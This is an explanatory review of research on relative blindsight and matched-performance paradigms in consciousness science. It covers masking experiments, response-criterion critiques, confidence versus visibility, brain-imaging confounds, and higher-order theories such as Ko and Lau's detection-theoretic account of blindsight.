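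Some theorists might object to matching accuracy. In global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, which may also improve how the brain processes it. If awareness normally helps people answer correctly, then equalising accuracy removes part of what awareness does, and the remaining difference may be the least important part. Higher-order theorists have less reason to object, because they expect awareness to depend on a separate process that evaluates the results of sensory processing. People's views on the value of matching therefore depend partly on the theories the experiments are supposed to test.

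Morales and colleagues suggest combining designs with different weaknesses. Experimenters can repeatedly show an identical faint stimulus that the person sees only some of the time, but accuracy then differs between seen and unseen trials. In a performance-matched experiment, accuracy is equal but the stimuli differ. Brain activity that accompanies awareness in both designs would be hard to attribute to either accuracy or the stimulus.

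## Does relative blindsight survive stricter controls?

Lau and Passingham's critics accept that people say "seen" less often at the shorter delay while identifying the shape equally well, and two teams of them got the same result. The critics dispute the explanation, arguing that people used different cues at the two delays, or that the difference comes from how people answered the questions.

### What people saw at each delay

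The visual system merges brief events that follow each other closely. One test uses a five-by-five grid of dots with one dot missing. Psychologists flash 12 of the dots, then the other 12, and ask where the gap is. If the second flash starts within about 40 milliseconds of the first, people see a single grid and find the gap almost every time. Beyond about 100 milliseconds, they see two separate groups and do little better than guess. *The effects of spatial and temporal cueing on metacontrast masking* gives a similar limit for masked shapes, reporting that people see target and mask as one object when the two start no more than about 60 milliseconds apart.

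Lau and Passingham's two SOAs, 33 and 100 milliseconds, fall on opposite sides of that limit. Jannati and Di Lollo worked out that at the short SOA, the white target and white mask would have fused into one white figure. The opening in the mask had to fit both a square and a diamond, so either target left four small black triangles of background showing. People could work out the target's shape from where the triangles were, without seeing its outline. At the long SOA, the target would have appeared on its own, so people could see its outline directly.

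Both cues could support the same accuracy, but if the triangles were less conspicuous than a bright outline, people would be more inclined to say they had guessed. Jannati and Di Lollo call this last step speculative. The general point has other support. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* reports that the SOA at which masking is strongest depends on which feature people are judging.

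They then designed a task in which fusing target and mask gave no extra cue. The target was two columns of three dots with one dot missing, and the mask was further columns of dots on either side. Twenty-two students said whether the missing dot was on the left or the right, then whether they had seen the target or guessed. Accuracy was the same at SOAs of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and it was also the same at 56 and 112. Within each pair of SOAs, the students also reported seeing the target about equally often.

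The missing effect is weaker evidence against relative blindsight than it may seem. A test on 22 people would detect an effect as large as the one Jannati and Di Lollo had found with squares and diamonds only about seven times in ten. Reports of seeing also fell below accuracy at the shortest SOAs, which Jannati and Di Lollo attributed to the crowded look of the display. And the new task changed more than the cue, because people looked for a gap instead of identifying a shape.

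A third experiment showed how sensitive the reports were to wording. Eleven new students did the dot task, but the instructions told them to press "seen" if they "think" they saw the target, instead of if they "actually saw" it. Accuracy did not change, but reports of seeing rose so sharply, especially at intermediate SOAs, that they no longer varied reliably with the SOA. Jannati and Di Lollo still think relative blindsight is possible in principle, but doubt that metacontrast masking can demonstrate it.

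In *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016), Peters, Ro and Lau reply that Lau's laboratory has since repeated the effect with stimuli whose cues are better matched across SOAs, and they refer readers to those studies for the details. They also acknowledge that the 2006 experiment did not carefully monitor the timing of its stimuli, and that the laboratory has stopped using the method, mainly because the effect was "small (though replicable)".

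### Bias in the answers

Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, attribute relative blindsight to response bias, both in naming the shape and in reporting awareness. Their first concern is that people may favour one shape. Suppose someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 favours "square" so strongly that they correctly identify 98 per cent of squares but only 50 per cent of diamonds. They will score 74 per cent overall, the same as an unbiased person with a sensitivity of only 1.3. If people had this bias only at the longer SOA, their accuracy could be the same at both SOAs even though their sensitivity was higher at the longer one. That higher sensitivity could explain why they reported seeing more.

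A two-alternative forced choice avoids this problem by presenting both shapes on every trial and asking for their positions or order. When Balsdon and Azzopardi measured performance this way, relative blindsight disappeared.

Peters and colleagues answer that people had little reason to favour one of two equally bright shapes, and even less reason to do so at only one SOA. They add that the effect remained when Lau's laboratory measured performance by d′, which a preference for one shape does not distort. Bias therefore probably does not explain the matched accuracy, but their reply does not explain why the effect disappeared in the forced-choice test.

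Balsdon and Azzopardi also varied what counted as "seen". They used four SOAs and asked people to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. They found relative blindsight at the two easiest SOAs when they counted ratings of 3 and 4 as "seen", but it disappeared when they counted every rating above 1.

Peters and colleagues say this will happen with any real difference if the cut-off is extreme enough. Americans are heavier on average than people in Hong Kong, but if "overweight" meant more than 50 pounds, nearly everyone in both places would qualify. The same thing happens in the previous section's grating example, where condition B doubles both the signal and the noise of condition A.

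| Evidence needed for a "seen" report | Condition A | Condition B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beyond 0.2 in either direction | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Beyond 2 | 16% | 52% | 36 points |
| Beyond 6 | 0% | 2% | 2 points |

The reply is statistically correct, but a cut-off just above 1 is less arbitrary than one at 50 pounds. People naturally give guesses the lowest rating, so this cut-off best matches the original question of whether they had seen the target or guessed. If the two SOAs differ only in how often people are very sure, the effect is more about degrees of confidence than about whether people saw anything.

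Finally, Balsdon and Azzopardi used the confidence ratings to compute bias-free measures of both performance and awareness, and found no relative blindsight. Such a measure of awareness depends on how well the ratings track performance, not on how high they are. Conditions A and B differ only in scale, so it would give the same value for both, even though people are highly confident three times as often in B. It therefore could not detect this kind of relative blindsight. Peters and colleagues argue that, for questions about subjective experience, the criterion "may well be the very measure we should focus on".

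### How far reports can move

The criterion is hard to rely on because people can change their reports while their experience stays the same. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, people looked for a square hidden in a rapid stream of textures. In some blocks they lost a little money each time they missed a square, and in others each time they reported one that was not there. Their criterion (c) moved from −0.30 to 0.73, while their sensitivity changed only from 2.12 to 2.39. At those values, a person would report about 91 per cent of the squares in the first kind of block and 68 per cent in the second.

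A second group rated each trial on the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale and was told to go by what they actually experienced. Their criterion moved even further, from −0.59 to 0.60, so a finer scale does not prevent this kind of influence on reports. About two thirds of the consciousness researchers who answered a survey said that shifts caused by rewards do not change experience.

In experiments on relative blindsight, however, the rewards are the same in both conditions. The experimenters also mix the conditions at random, so general caution cannot explain the difference. People would have to be more cautious about some displays than others. That is easiest to imagine in Lau and Passingham's experiment, where a fused figure and a separate shape look different enough for people to treat them differently.

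The experiments that raise signal and noise together avoid most of the specific objections. People judge the tilt of a grating in both conditions, rather than switching from an outline to a pattern of triangles. Samaha's team matched d′ as well as percentage correct, and compared average ratings instead of relying on one cut-off. Peters and colleagues regard Koizumi's and Rahnev's experiments as better ways to study the question than metacontrast masking.

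These designs are still open to the objection that relative blindsight is only a difference in criterion, because they work by shifting the evidence relative to a fixed criterion. As in the dispute over GY, the force of this objection depends on whether the criterion is part of perception or part of how subjects answer.

### Accuracy without any awareness

Balsdon and Azzopardi also tested for what they call absolute blindsight, a gap between performance and awareness that can occur without two matched conditions. They based the test on Azzopardi and Cowey's study of GY, who was more sensitive to still targets in forced choice than in yes/no detection. Healthy people were equally sensitive whether they named a single masked shape or chose between two.

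Peters and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison. Detecting a stimulus requires telling something from nothing, which a lack of awareness might impair. Naming a shape as a square or a diamond requires comparing two equally strong stimuli, a sort of task GY can do well. Equal scores on two tasks of that sort would be expected whether or not people were aware of the shapes.

They make a similar complaint about the 2013 study that used magnetic pulses to disrupt V1 in healthy people. In its supposed forced-choice test, people judged which way a single patch tilted, so the √2 rule does not apply. The patches were also so faint that people did poorly even without a pulse. An earlier experiment with brighter stimuli and stronger pulses had found that people could judge the tilt and colour of targets they reported not seeing. So the 2013 study does not settle whether magnetic pulses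 can produce blindsight, though the earlier one relied on people's yes-or-no reports and may have overstated the effect.

A better check is the betting test in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*. People judge a grating's tilt in two intervals, one of them blank, and bet on one of their two judgements. Nine people each completed about 2,600 trials. The grating appeared for 33 to 40 milliseconds, with three masks before it and three after. In the first experiment, people did not know that one interval was blank. Three of them then repeated the task knowing this and receiving feedback on their bets.

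Peters and Lau found no range of faint gratings for which people judged the tilt better than chance but bet at random. When people judged the tilt correctly 75 per cent of the time, they bet on the interval with the grating 68.6 per cent of the time.

To find out whether the shortfall from 75 per cent meant that people lacked some insight, Peters and Lau simulated an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of noisy evidence. For each interval, the model receives two numbers, the evidence for a left tilt and the evidence for a right tilt. The grating's strength is not one of its inputs, so it averages over all possible strengths to calculate the probability of each tilt. It picks the more probable tilt in each interval, then bets on the interval where its choice is more likely to be correct. The model falls short of 75 per cent by a similar amount to the participants.

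The model allows better bets than the simple one described earlier, which would reach only 57 per cent. The simple model keeps only the balance of evidence between left and right, so it treats a blank like a grating with evenly balanced evidence. This model keeps separate numbers for left and right, so it can distinguish a strong grating from a blank.

To imitate blindsight, Peters and Lau then made the model worse at betting by adding noise after it had judged the tilt. The more noise they added, the worse the model matched people's behaviour. The ideal model accounted for 56.5 per cent of the variance on average, and the three noisier versions for 56.3, 55.5 and 53.9 per cent. The trend was statistically reliable, but the differences were small, and the model fitted three of the 12 data sets slightly better with some added noise. The experiment rules out a large gap between accuracy and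 awareness in these conditions but is much less informative about a small one.

People may also have been betting on a feeling of being right without seeing anything. Peters and Lau count such a hunch as awareness if it tracks the stimulus. In a control experiment, they had people choose the interval that looked more visible, and the results were similar. In their survey, 94 per cent of respondents believed in subliminal perception, but 64 per cent did not think anyone had convincingly demonstrated it.

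The later test with faces examined whether people could see a face clearly without being aware of the features that revealed its emotion. Twenty-nine people judged whether each of two faces was happy or fearful, although one was neutral, and bet on one of the judgements. They identified faint emotions 61 per cent of the time and the strongest 90 per cent of the time. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* reports that people who could identify the emotion could also bet sensibly.

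None of this counts against relative blindsight. Even if people begin to notice a stimulus at the same strength at which they begin to judge it correctly, one of two stimuli above that strength can seem clearer than the other when people judge both equally well.

### Confidence and visibility

If confidence and visibility are different things, the later experiments on confidence cannot answer objections to the reports of seeing in Lau and Passingham's study. In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016) had 20 people rate both on every trial. A small striped patch appeared for a fifth of a second at one of six contrasts, including zero. People said whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical, then marked on one scale how clearly they had seen the stripes and on another how confident they were in their answer. Half of them rated visibility first.

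| Measure | Confidence | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating with no stripes | 25% of the scale | 14% of the scale |
| Average rating at the highest contrast | 92% of the scale | 73% of the scale |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with contrast when the answer was right | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with contrast when the answer was wrong | 0.05 | 0.20 |

People often felt confident about stripes they said they had barely seen. When they rated visibility in the bottom quarter of the scale, they rated confidence above that quarter on 38 per cent of trials. The reverse happened on only about 4 per cent of the trials where they rated confidence in the bottom quarter.

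The difference in metacognitive sensitivity does not depend on where people set their cut-offs, so it would not be explained by people using the two scales differently, as they may, since a quarter of the way along need not mean the same on both. Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's sensitivity to the stripes allowed (1.1 on the same scale), and visibility ratings did so less than half as well. Visibility ratings still rose with contrast when the orientation answer was wrong, so people seem to have noticed that there was more to see even when they misjudged it.

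Other experiments had less consistent results. In a task with masked objects, the Perceptual Awareness Scale predicted accuracy better than confidence did, perhaps because ratings on the scale also partly reflect confidence. With masked faces, the result depended on whether people gave the rating before or after naming the expression.

*Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* sets out three explanations for the difference between visibility and confidence ratings. People may use the same evidence for both but apply a stricter criterion to visibility. Confidence may involve an additional process, such as one that checks for errors. Or visibility may depend more on features that are irrelevant to the task. If someone judges the direction of stripes, for example, their visibility rating may also reflect how well they saw the size or colour of the patch. The paper's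 model represents this influence as a weight, which is zero if the rating depends only on evidence for the judged feature and increases as the rating depends more on the overall strength of the stimulus.

The third explanation would be a problem for the experiments that raise signal and noise together. A grating with twice the contrast may look clearer because the image is stronger, even though the extra strength does not help people judge its tilt. Their experience would then really differ, but matching their accuracy would not have matched what they perceived.

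### How large the effect is, and whether it is an effect on experience

The difference in reports is small in both Jannati and Di Lollo's replication and Koizumi's work with opposing gratings. The gap between GY's two visual fields at matched accuracy is much larger, so the two effects may not have the same cause.

It is well established that people can report different levels of awareness or confidence at equal accuracy. With metacontrast masking, the most likely reason is that they saw an outline at one delay and a pattern of small gaps at the other. This would be a difference in experience, but it would not show that people can take in the same information with more or less awareness of it. When experimenters raise both signal and noise, the well-supported difference is in confidence.

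Inferring experience from confidence requires a further argument. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau's 2012 account of blindsight simply assumes that criterion and confidence reports reveal what patients visually experience. Researchers make the same assumption when they treat higher confidence in healthy people as evidence of richer vision.

Experimenters could adapt the betting test by showing a weak grating in weak noise and a strong grating in strong noise on the same trial, matched for accuracy, and asking which judgement people trust more. In the worked example, people would choose the judgement from condition B about 72 per cent of the time, without using any cut-off for "seen" or "sure". On other trials, experimenters could ask which grating looked clearer. If people trusted the judgement from condition B more but found its grating no clearer, the effect would be on confidence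 alone.

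## What do brain scans show when performance is matched?

Lau and Passingham scanned people during the masking task with functional MRI (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. They compared the two SOAs to see what brain activity accompanied the extra "seen" reports at the longer one.

Only one area differed, the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (area 46), which was more active at the longer SOA. It lies on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, in a region that researchers often link to monitoring and control. According to the passages on MindBlog, activity in the parietal cortex did not differ significantly even at a lenient statistical threshold.

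When Lau and Passingham instead compared correct with incorrect answers, combining both SOAs, they found differences across the ventral (lower) prefrontal, premotor, parietal and temporal cortex. Earlier studies had linked a similar network to consciousness. Lau and Passingham suggested that some of the parietal activity in those studies reflected performance, since people usually do better when they are aware of a stimulus.

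The lack of a parietal difference is weak evidence on its own. People were partly aware of the target at both SOAs, so any change in the parietal cortex may have been too small to detect. Comparing right and wrong answers also does not isolate performance, because people probably said "seen" more often when they were right. If area 46 tracks awareness, it should therefore have appeared in that comparison too, but it is not listed.

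*Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* reports a further analysis that ruled out stimulus timing as the cause of the activity in area 46. This does not fully answer Jannati and Di Lollo, who think people saw a separate outline at one SOA and a fused figure with small gaps at the other. Area 46 might respond to that difference. Effort is a less likely explanation, because working out a shape from gaps should be harder, but the activity was higher when the outline was visible. If Balsdon and Azzopardi are right that biased answers hid a difference in sensitivity, the activity may reflect better perception.

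An online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*. Maniscalco and Lau did this replication in 2016, reproducing the behavioural result but not repeating the brain scan.

### The same display, seen and unseen

A team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel kept the display the same and let awareness vary on its own. Eighteen people lay in a scanner while a picture of a face or a tool flashed repeatedly to one eye for six seconds, in one quarter of the display. Changing patterns shown to the other eye, a method called continuous flash suppression, often hid the picture. After a pause, people chose the quarter where the picture had been, guessing if necessary. They then said whether they had seen nothing, parts of the picture or all of it.

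People reported seeing nothing on 55 per cent of trials. On those trials they still chose the correct quarter 43 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. When they reported seeing something, they were correct about 91 per cent of the time.

One study compared the trials on which people saw something with those on which they saw nothing but chose correctly. Two areas of visual cortex that process objects and part of the parietal cortex were more active when people saw the picture. A whole-brain search found the same effect in the inferior frontal gyrus, which is lower on the frontal lobe than area 46. Activity in the early visual cortex did not differ, although its strong response to the flashing patterns could have hidden a difference.

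| | Lau and Passingham | Weizmann team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changed between conditions | Delay between target and mask | Only what people reported |
| Accuracy with more and less awareness | About equal | About 91% and 43%, then correct trials only |
| Visual cortex | No difference | Object areas more active |
| Parietal cortex | No difference | More active |
| Prefrontal cortex | Area 46 more active | Inferior frontal gyrus more active |

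Part of the conflict may come from the stimuli. The Weizmann team pointed out that Lau and Passingham's target and mask were both simple shapes, so object areas were unlikely to respond to them differently. An absence of activity there is therefore weak evidence about whether those areas contribute to awareness.

A more serious problem with the Weizmann result is that the researchers equated accuracy by selecting correct trials, so lucky guesses distort the comparison. If people either located the picture or guessed among the four quarters, a score of 43 per cent on the "nothing" trials means they located it on 24 per cent of those trials and guessed right on another 19 per cent. So about 44 per cent of the correct "nothing" trials were lucky guesses, compared with about 3 per cent of the correct trials on which people saw something. The visual areas may have been more active when people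 saw something simply because more information about the picture had reached them.

The team tried to correct for guessing by using brain activity on incorrect trials to estimate what lucky guesses contributed. This correction assumes that a lucky guess and a wrong answer involve the same brain activity. It also doesn't show whether the signal was equally strong on trials where people really did locate the picture.

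The team also looked for activity that tracked accuracy when people saw nothing. Average activity in the object and parietal areas was no higher when they chose correctly than when they chose wrongly. But the team also used a computer program to read the picture's location from patterns in early visual cortex. The better people were at locating unseen pictures, the more the program's accuracy on their correct trials exceeded its accuracy on their incorrect ones (a correlation of 0.61). With 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.84, so this is only a hint that early visual cortex supplied the information for their guesses.

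These two experiments suit the combined approach that Morales and colleagues recommend, since one matches accuracy but changes the display, and the other keeps the display the same but lets accuracy vary. Both showed activity in the frontal lobes, but in different parts, so combining them does not single out any area. GY's scan adds to the disagreement because activity in his parietal cortex did differ when accuracy was matched.

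### Did the activity come from having to report?

Critics of theories that place consciousness in the prefrontal cortex often argue that activity there comes from reporting an experience, not from having it. A 2001 experiment by Stanislas Dehaene's team shows why this worry is reasonable. People saw masked words and reported a word whenever they thought one had appeared. Prefrontal activity rose when they detected a word, but they had something to report only on those trials, so the activity could have come from either the experience or the report.

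In *Minority Reports*, Michel and Morales accept that objection to the 2001 experiment but not to Lau and Passingham's. Lau and Passingham asked participants on every trial to identify the shape and to say whether they had seen it or guessed, so the effort of reporting should have been about the same at both SOAs.

A more refined version of the objection is that only people who see a shape have to keep it in mind until they answer. Michel and Morales reply that Lau and Passingham's participants had to answer the question about the shape whether or not they had seen it, and did so equally well at both SOAs. For the question about awareness, they had to remember only whether they had seen the target, and there is no obvious reason why remembering "seen" should use different brain mechanisms from remembering "not seen".

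This is a good answer to the claim that reporting alone produced the activity, though it is weaker evidence that activity differed between seen and unseen trials. Michel and Morales describe activity that rose only on seen trials, but Lau and Passingham compared the two SOAs, each of which included both seen and unseen trials.

Michel and Morales also cite experiments in which information about unseen stimuli reached the prefrontal cortex. In 2015, Moti Salti and colleagues asked people to locate masked stimuli and recorded electrical and magnetic signals from their heads. The researchers could read the location from signals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex even when people located the stimulus correctly without seeing it, though they could read it more accurately when people had seen it. If people were keeping the location in mind in both cases, memory alone would not explain the difference.

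Recordings from monkeys more directly separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to responding. Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder trained monkeys to detect faint stimuli but did not tell them which response meant "seen" until after a delay. During the delay, some prefrontal cells fired for "seen" and others for "not seen", but only the "seen" cells had also responded while the stimulus was on the screen. The monkeys could not yet plan a movement, so this early activity was not preparation for one.

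In a 2005 touch experiment, Victor de Lafuente and Ranulfo Romo lit up the correct button for monkeys before the stimulus arrived. Cells in a frontal area involved in planning movement responded almost exactly as they did when the monkeys had to work out the answer themselves. If those cells had represented only the choice of button, they should have responded when it lit up.

These recordings show that some frontal activity does not come from choosing or preparing a response, but performance was not matched. A monkey that misses a faint stimulus has probably received a weaker signal than one that detects it. Lau and Passingham did match accuracy, but they always required a report.

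Researchers have also tried removing the report, for example by inferring what people see from their eye movements. Michel and Morales say that most experiments of this kind still find prefrontal activity only on conscious trials. They blame the negative results on the limited sensitivity of fMRI, and recordings from inside monkeys' brains have shown prefrontal activity more clearly than scans of people have. But if people do nothing during an experiment, researchers cannot check that they perceive the stimulus equally well in both conditions.

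### Did it come from confidence?

Confidence could still explain the activity even when reporting demands are equal. Lau and Passingham's question about awareness let people answer "guessed", which describes confidence as much as vision. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* shows experimentally that confidence and vision can differ. Area 46 may therefore have been more active at the longer SOA because people were surer of their answers.

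In one study of 35 people, activity in the visual cortex was the best guide to which stimulus had appeared, while activity in prefrontal areas was the best guide to whether the person had detected one. But people's confidence tended to differ between "present" and "absent" answers. When the researchers selected trials so that confidence was equal for both, the prefrontal pattern changed markedly. Some of the activity that had seemed to reflect whether a stimulus was visible therefore depended on confidence.

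There is also evidence that changing prefrontal activity can change confidence. In 2016, Cortese and colleagues identified patterns of activity in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex that correlated with confidence in a perceptual judgement. Rewarding people for producing these patterns changed how confident they said they were in judging the direction of moving dots.

Deciding what a stimulus is and judging confidence in that decision may involve some of the same brain areas. *Overlapping and unique neural circuits are activated during perceptual decision making* (2020) cites recordings in which researchers could read both judgements from the same neurons, as well as experiments that point to separate circuits. So researchers cannot tell from prefrontal activity on a scan whether the area is making the decision or evaluating it.

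Morales and colleagues cite studies in which magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, or damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, reduced metacognitive sensitivity without reducing accuracy. This supports a role for these areas in judging one's own answers, but that judgment could get worse with or without a change in visual experience.

### How caution distorts the brain data

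Many studies, including the Weizmann one, sort trials into "seen" and "unseen" after the experiment and compare brain activity between the two groups. Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues explain in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* that this makes the results depend on how cautious people are about saying they saw something, even if their perception stays the same.

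The person in the earlier example has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and their internal signal averages 2 on stimulus trials. Here we assume that the brain activity researchers measure rises in step with that signal. The table shows the average signal on stimulus trials the person calls seen and on those they call unseen, for different thresholds of signal strength needed to answer "seen".

| Signal needed for "seen" | Stimuli called seen | Average signal when seen | Average signal when unseen | Gap |
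| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 16% | 3.53 | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.37 | 1.94 | 2.43 |

When a person adopts a stricter criterion for reporting "seen", the average signal rises in both the "seen" and "unseen" groups. This happens because the signals that move from "seen" to "unseen" were the weakest in the first group and are the strongest in the second.

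Someone who needs a signal of 3 to report seeing a stimulus will seem to process unseen stimuli more than three times as strongly as someone who needs a signal of 1. A researcher might take this as evidence that the more cautious person has strong unconscious processing, even though both people receive the same signals. The criterion also changes the difference in signal between seen and unseen stimuli, which many studies use to look for the basis of consciousness.

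Fahrenfort's team checked this using recordings of electrical activity from the scalp (EEG), made during the experiments described earlier, in which people looked for a square in a stream of textures and lost money either for misses or for false alarms. The researchers trained a computer program to tell trials with a square from trials without one. When they sorted the trials by what people reported, the program did better on recordings from the blocks that penalized false alarms, at 266 and 430 milliseconds after the texture appeared but not at 137 milliseconds. When they left the trials unsorted, the program did about equally well in both kinds of block, so the sorting had produced the difference.

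In the first experiment, 16 people gave yes/no answers, and the effect appeared only on trials reported as unseen. In the second, 26 other people used the Perceptual Awareness Scale, and the effect appeared mainly on trials where they reported at least a brief glimpse. The team attributes this change to lower sensitivity in the second experiment, where the square was visible for 30 milliseconds instead of 40. That may not fully explain it, because, judging by their average scores, people in the second experiment still reported at least a glimpse of about 58 per cent of squares in the cautious blocks and 89 per cent in the others. At those rates, the simple model above predicts a larger change in the average for unseen stimuli than for seen ones.

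The Perceptual Awareness Scale does not stop people from shifting their criteria, because its four answers require three criteria instead of one and people can shift all three. The instructions told people to go by their experience, but also to choose the lowest step only if they were completely convinced that no square had appeared. Someone following this second instruction reports a belief about the display as well as an experience. The experiment therefore shows that the scale's labels alone do not keep people's criteria fixed, though clearer instructions and no penalties might make them more stable.

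Fahrenfort's team includes the Weizmann experiment among the studies at risk, and the experiment's results suggest that people were cautious. They reported seeing about 45 per cent of the pictures but gave a rating above "nothing" on only about 4 per cent of trials without one. In signal detection theory, these rates give a criterion (c) of nearly 1, although only 11 of the 18 people did trials without a picture, and they did few such trials. Many "nothing" trials could have involved a moderately strong signal, which would help explain why people often located pictures they said they had not seen.

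The Weizmann team had tested for this kind of bias. They reasoned that if some people located unseen pictures well because they were cautious, those people should need stronger brain activity before reporting that they saw a picture. They found no such relationship, but 18 people is too few to rule out a modest one.

Salti's experiment is also at risk from the criterion problem, as is a 2018 experiment by Bram van Vugt and colleagues, in which prefrontal activity rose when monkeys detected a faint stimulus but not when they missed it. Michel and Morales rely on both to show that prefrontal activity goes with seeing rather than reporting. The problem does not eliminate these results, but it means the difference between seen and unseen trials partly reflects how strong a signal the person or monkey required before reporting a stimulus.

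Lau and Passingham's main comparison avoids the sorting problem because it uses all the trials at each SOA, regardless of people's answers. It would still be misleading if people were more willing to say "seen" at the longer SOA for reasons unrelated to what they saw. Area 46 might then be involved in setting or applying the criterion for saying "seen". Researchers could test this by varying the penalties for misses and false alarms at both SOAs during a scan. If activity in area 46 rose whenever people became more willing to say "seen", even at the same SOA, that activity would reflect how they answered at least as much as what they experienced.

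## Do these findings support higher-order theories of consciousness?

Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious only if the brain also represents itself as having that perception. Activity in GY's visual system that registers a spot moving left is a first-order representation, because it is about the world. A representation of that perception is higher-order, because it is about something in GY's own mind. If the two are separate, a brain could have the first without the second, and so use visual information without any awareness of it. Many researchers describe blindsight this way.

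### Thoughts about seeing and checks on seeing

The philosopher David Rosenthal starts from the idea that nobody would call a perception conscious if the person were in no way aware of having it. He concludes that a perception becomes conscious when the person has a thought that they are having it. This thought need not be deliberate or conscious. It would be conscious only if the person had a further thought about it, so the theory does not need an endless series of thoughts. On this view, GY's brain registers the black disc, but he has no thought that he is seeing one.

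Lau replaces the higher-order thought with an automatic check. Cells in the visual cortex fire when something is there, but also when a person imagines it, and sometimes for no reason. According to his perceptual reality monitoring theory, a mechanism that probably depends on the prefrontal cortex sorts these cases, and a person consciously sees something only when the mechanism classifies the activity as a reliable sign of what is there at that moment. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes him as saying that blindsight "occurs when a first-order representation occurs without the corresponding higher-order representation".

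Stephen Fleming puts a similar idea into mathematical form in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (2019). He starts with a model in which the brain infers the causes of its sensory input, then adds a top layer that represents only the probability that the layers below contain anything at all. In such a model, the lower layers could represent "moving left" while the top layer represented "nothing there", and the person would guess the direction correctly while denying having seen a spot.

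Rosenthal's theory requires an ability to think about one's own mind, which is hard to measure in a vision experiment. Lau's check works much like a criterion in signal detection theory, so researchers can model it and compare the models with data.

### The argument from equal performance

Both GY and the healthy people in Lau and Passingham's experiment reported more awareness in one condition than in another, although they were equally accurate in both. Higher-order theorists reason that equal accuracy means equally good first-order processing, so the difference in awareness must depend on something else.

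Even if awareness requires something beyond the information needed for the task, that extra process need not be a higher-order representation. It could be feedback between visual areas, or the spread of information to the rest of the brain. The argument counts against any theory that equates awareness with having the information needed for the task, but several theories do not equate the two. To support the higher-order view in particular, Lau and his colleagues had to specify what the extra process does and show that it explains details the alternatives do not.

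### A criterion that does not adjust

In *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight suggests a link between conscious perception and metacognition* (2012), Ko and Lau try to explain four features of blindsight. Patients use an unusually conservative detection criterion, they have little confidence in their forced choices, and their confidence poorly predicts which choices are right. Their detection sensitivity is also lower than their forced-choice scores predict.

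Ko and Lau propose a single cause for blindsight. A healthy brain tracks how strong its visual signals usually are and how much they vary, and sets its detection criteria to match. Damage to V1 makes the signals much weaker, but the brain does not update these statistics, so it treats signals from real objects as noise.

The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. Before the injury, the signal averages 0 without a stimulus and 3 with one, the noise has a spread of 1, and the person says "yes" when the signal is above 1.5, halfway between the two averages. After the injury, the signal with a stimulus averages only 0.8, and the spread of the noise falls to 0.4.

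| | Before the injury | After, old criterion | After, adjusted criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal needed for "yes" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "Yes" to a stimulus | 93% | 4% | 84% |
| "Yes" to a blank | 7% | 0.01% | 16% |
| Right interval in forced choice | 98% | 92% | 92% |

If the patient keeps the old criterion, they deny nearly every stimulus but still pick the right interval 92 per cent of the time. Confidence falls for the same reason. Suppose left-tilted and right-tilted stripes now produce signals averaging −0.4 and 0.4, and the patient still needs a signal beyond 1.5 in either direction to feel sure. The patient then judges the tilt correctly on 84 per cent of trials but feels sure on only about 3 in 1,000.

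This explains the conservative criterion and the low confidence, but not the other two features. A steady criterion that is too high does not reduce sensitivity, and it would make confident answers rare but nearly always right. Both remaining features could come from the wobble in the criterion that Azzopardi and Cowey suspected in GY. A wobble with a spread of 0.4 hardly matters in the healthy field, where the noise has a spread of 1, but in the damaged field the noise also has a spread of 0.4, so the wobble makes detection look much worse than it is. The same wobble in the criterion for feeling sure would make confidence a worse guide to whether a guess is right. A brain that had rescaled its criteria to fit the weaker signals would presumably have shrunk the wobble too.

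Ko and Lau's simulations qualitatively reproduced all four features. Ko and Lau add that keeping track of one's own signals probably depends on the prefrontal cortex, so V1 damage may remove awareness partly through its effects on that region. In *HMeta-d*, Fleming finds it plausible that a patient's lack of insight and lack of visual experience both come from disrupted higher-order representations.

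The weak point of Ko and Lau's model is that it doesn't explain why GY's brain has failed to correct these statistics despite decades of practice with his blind field. Permanent damage to the updating mechanism would explain it, but then researchers should find that damage in other patients with V1 damage.

A study of stroke patients gives some evidence against a general failure of metacognition. Cavanaugh, Goris and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition for orientation discrimination*, trained seven people to judge direction or orientation at places in the blind field where they had performed at chance. Four became able to judge fine differences in orientation there, and they reported high confidence on 49 per cent of trials. The other three stayed near chance, at 57 per cent correct, and reported high confidence on only 6 per cent. Fitting a model to the answers gave no sign that the patients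 computed their confidence less reliably in the blind field than in the sighted one. With seven people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The recovered vision may also be conscious, in which case the results do not show what happens in blindsight. But the study does show that patients can learn, within a couple of years of a stroke, to use the visual signals that remain and to have sensible confidence in their judgements.

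Monkeys without V1 lean towards "yes", whereas Ko and Lau's model predicts caution. Yoshida and Isa reply that their monkeys were working for juice, not describing an experience, and that GY's caution also disappeared in the "yes or guess" task. This is fair, but it means that the criterion in the data depends on what the subject is trying to achieve, so a criterion fixed by old visual statistics can be at most part of the explanation.

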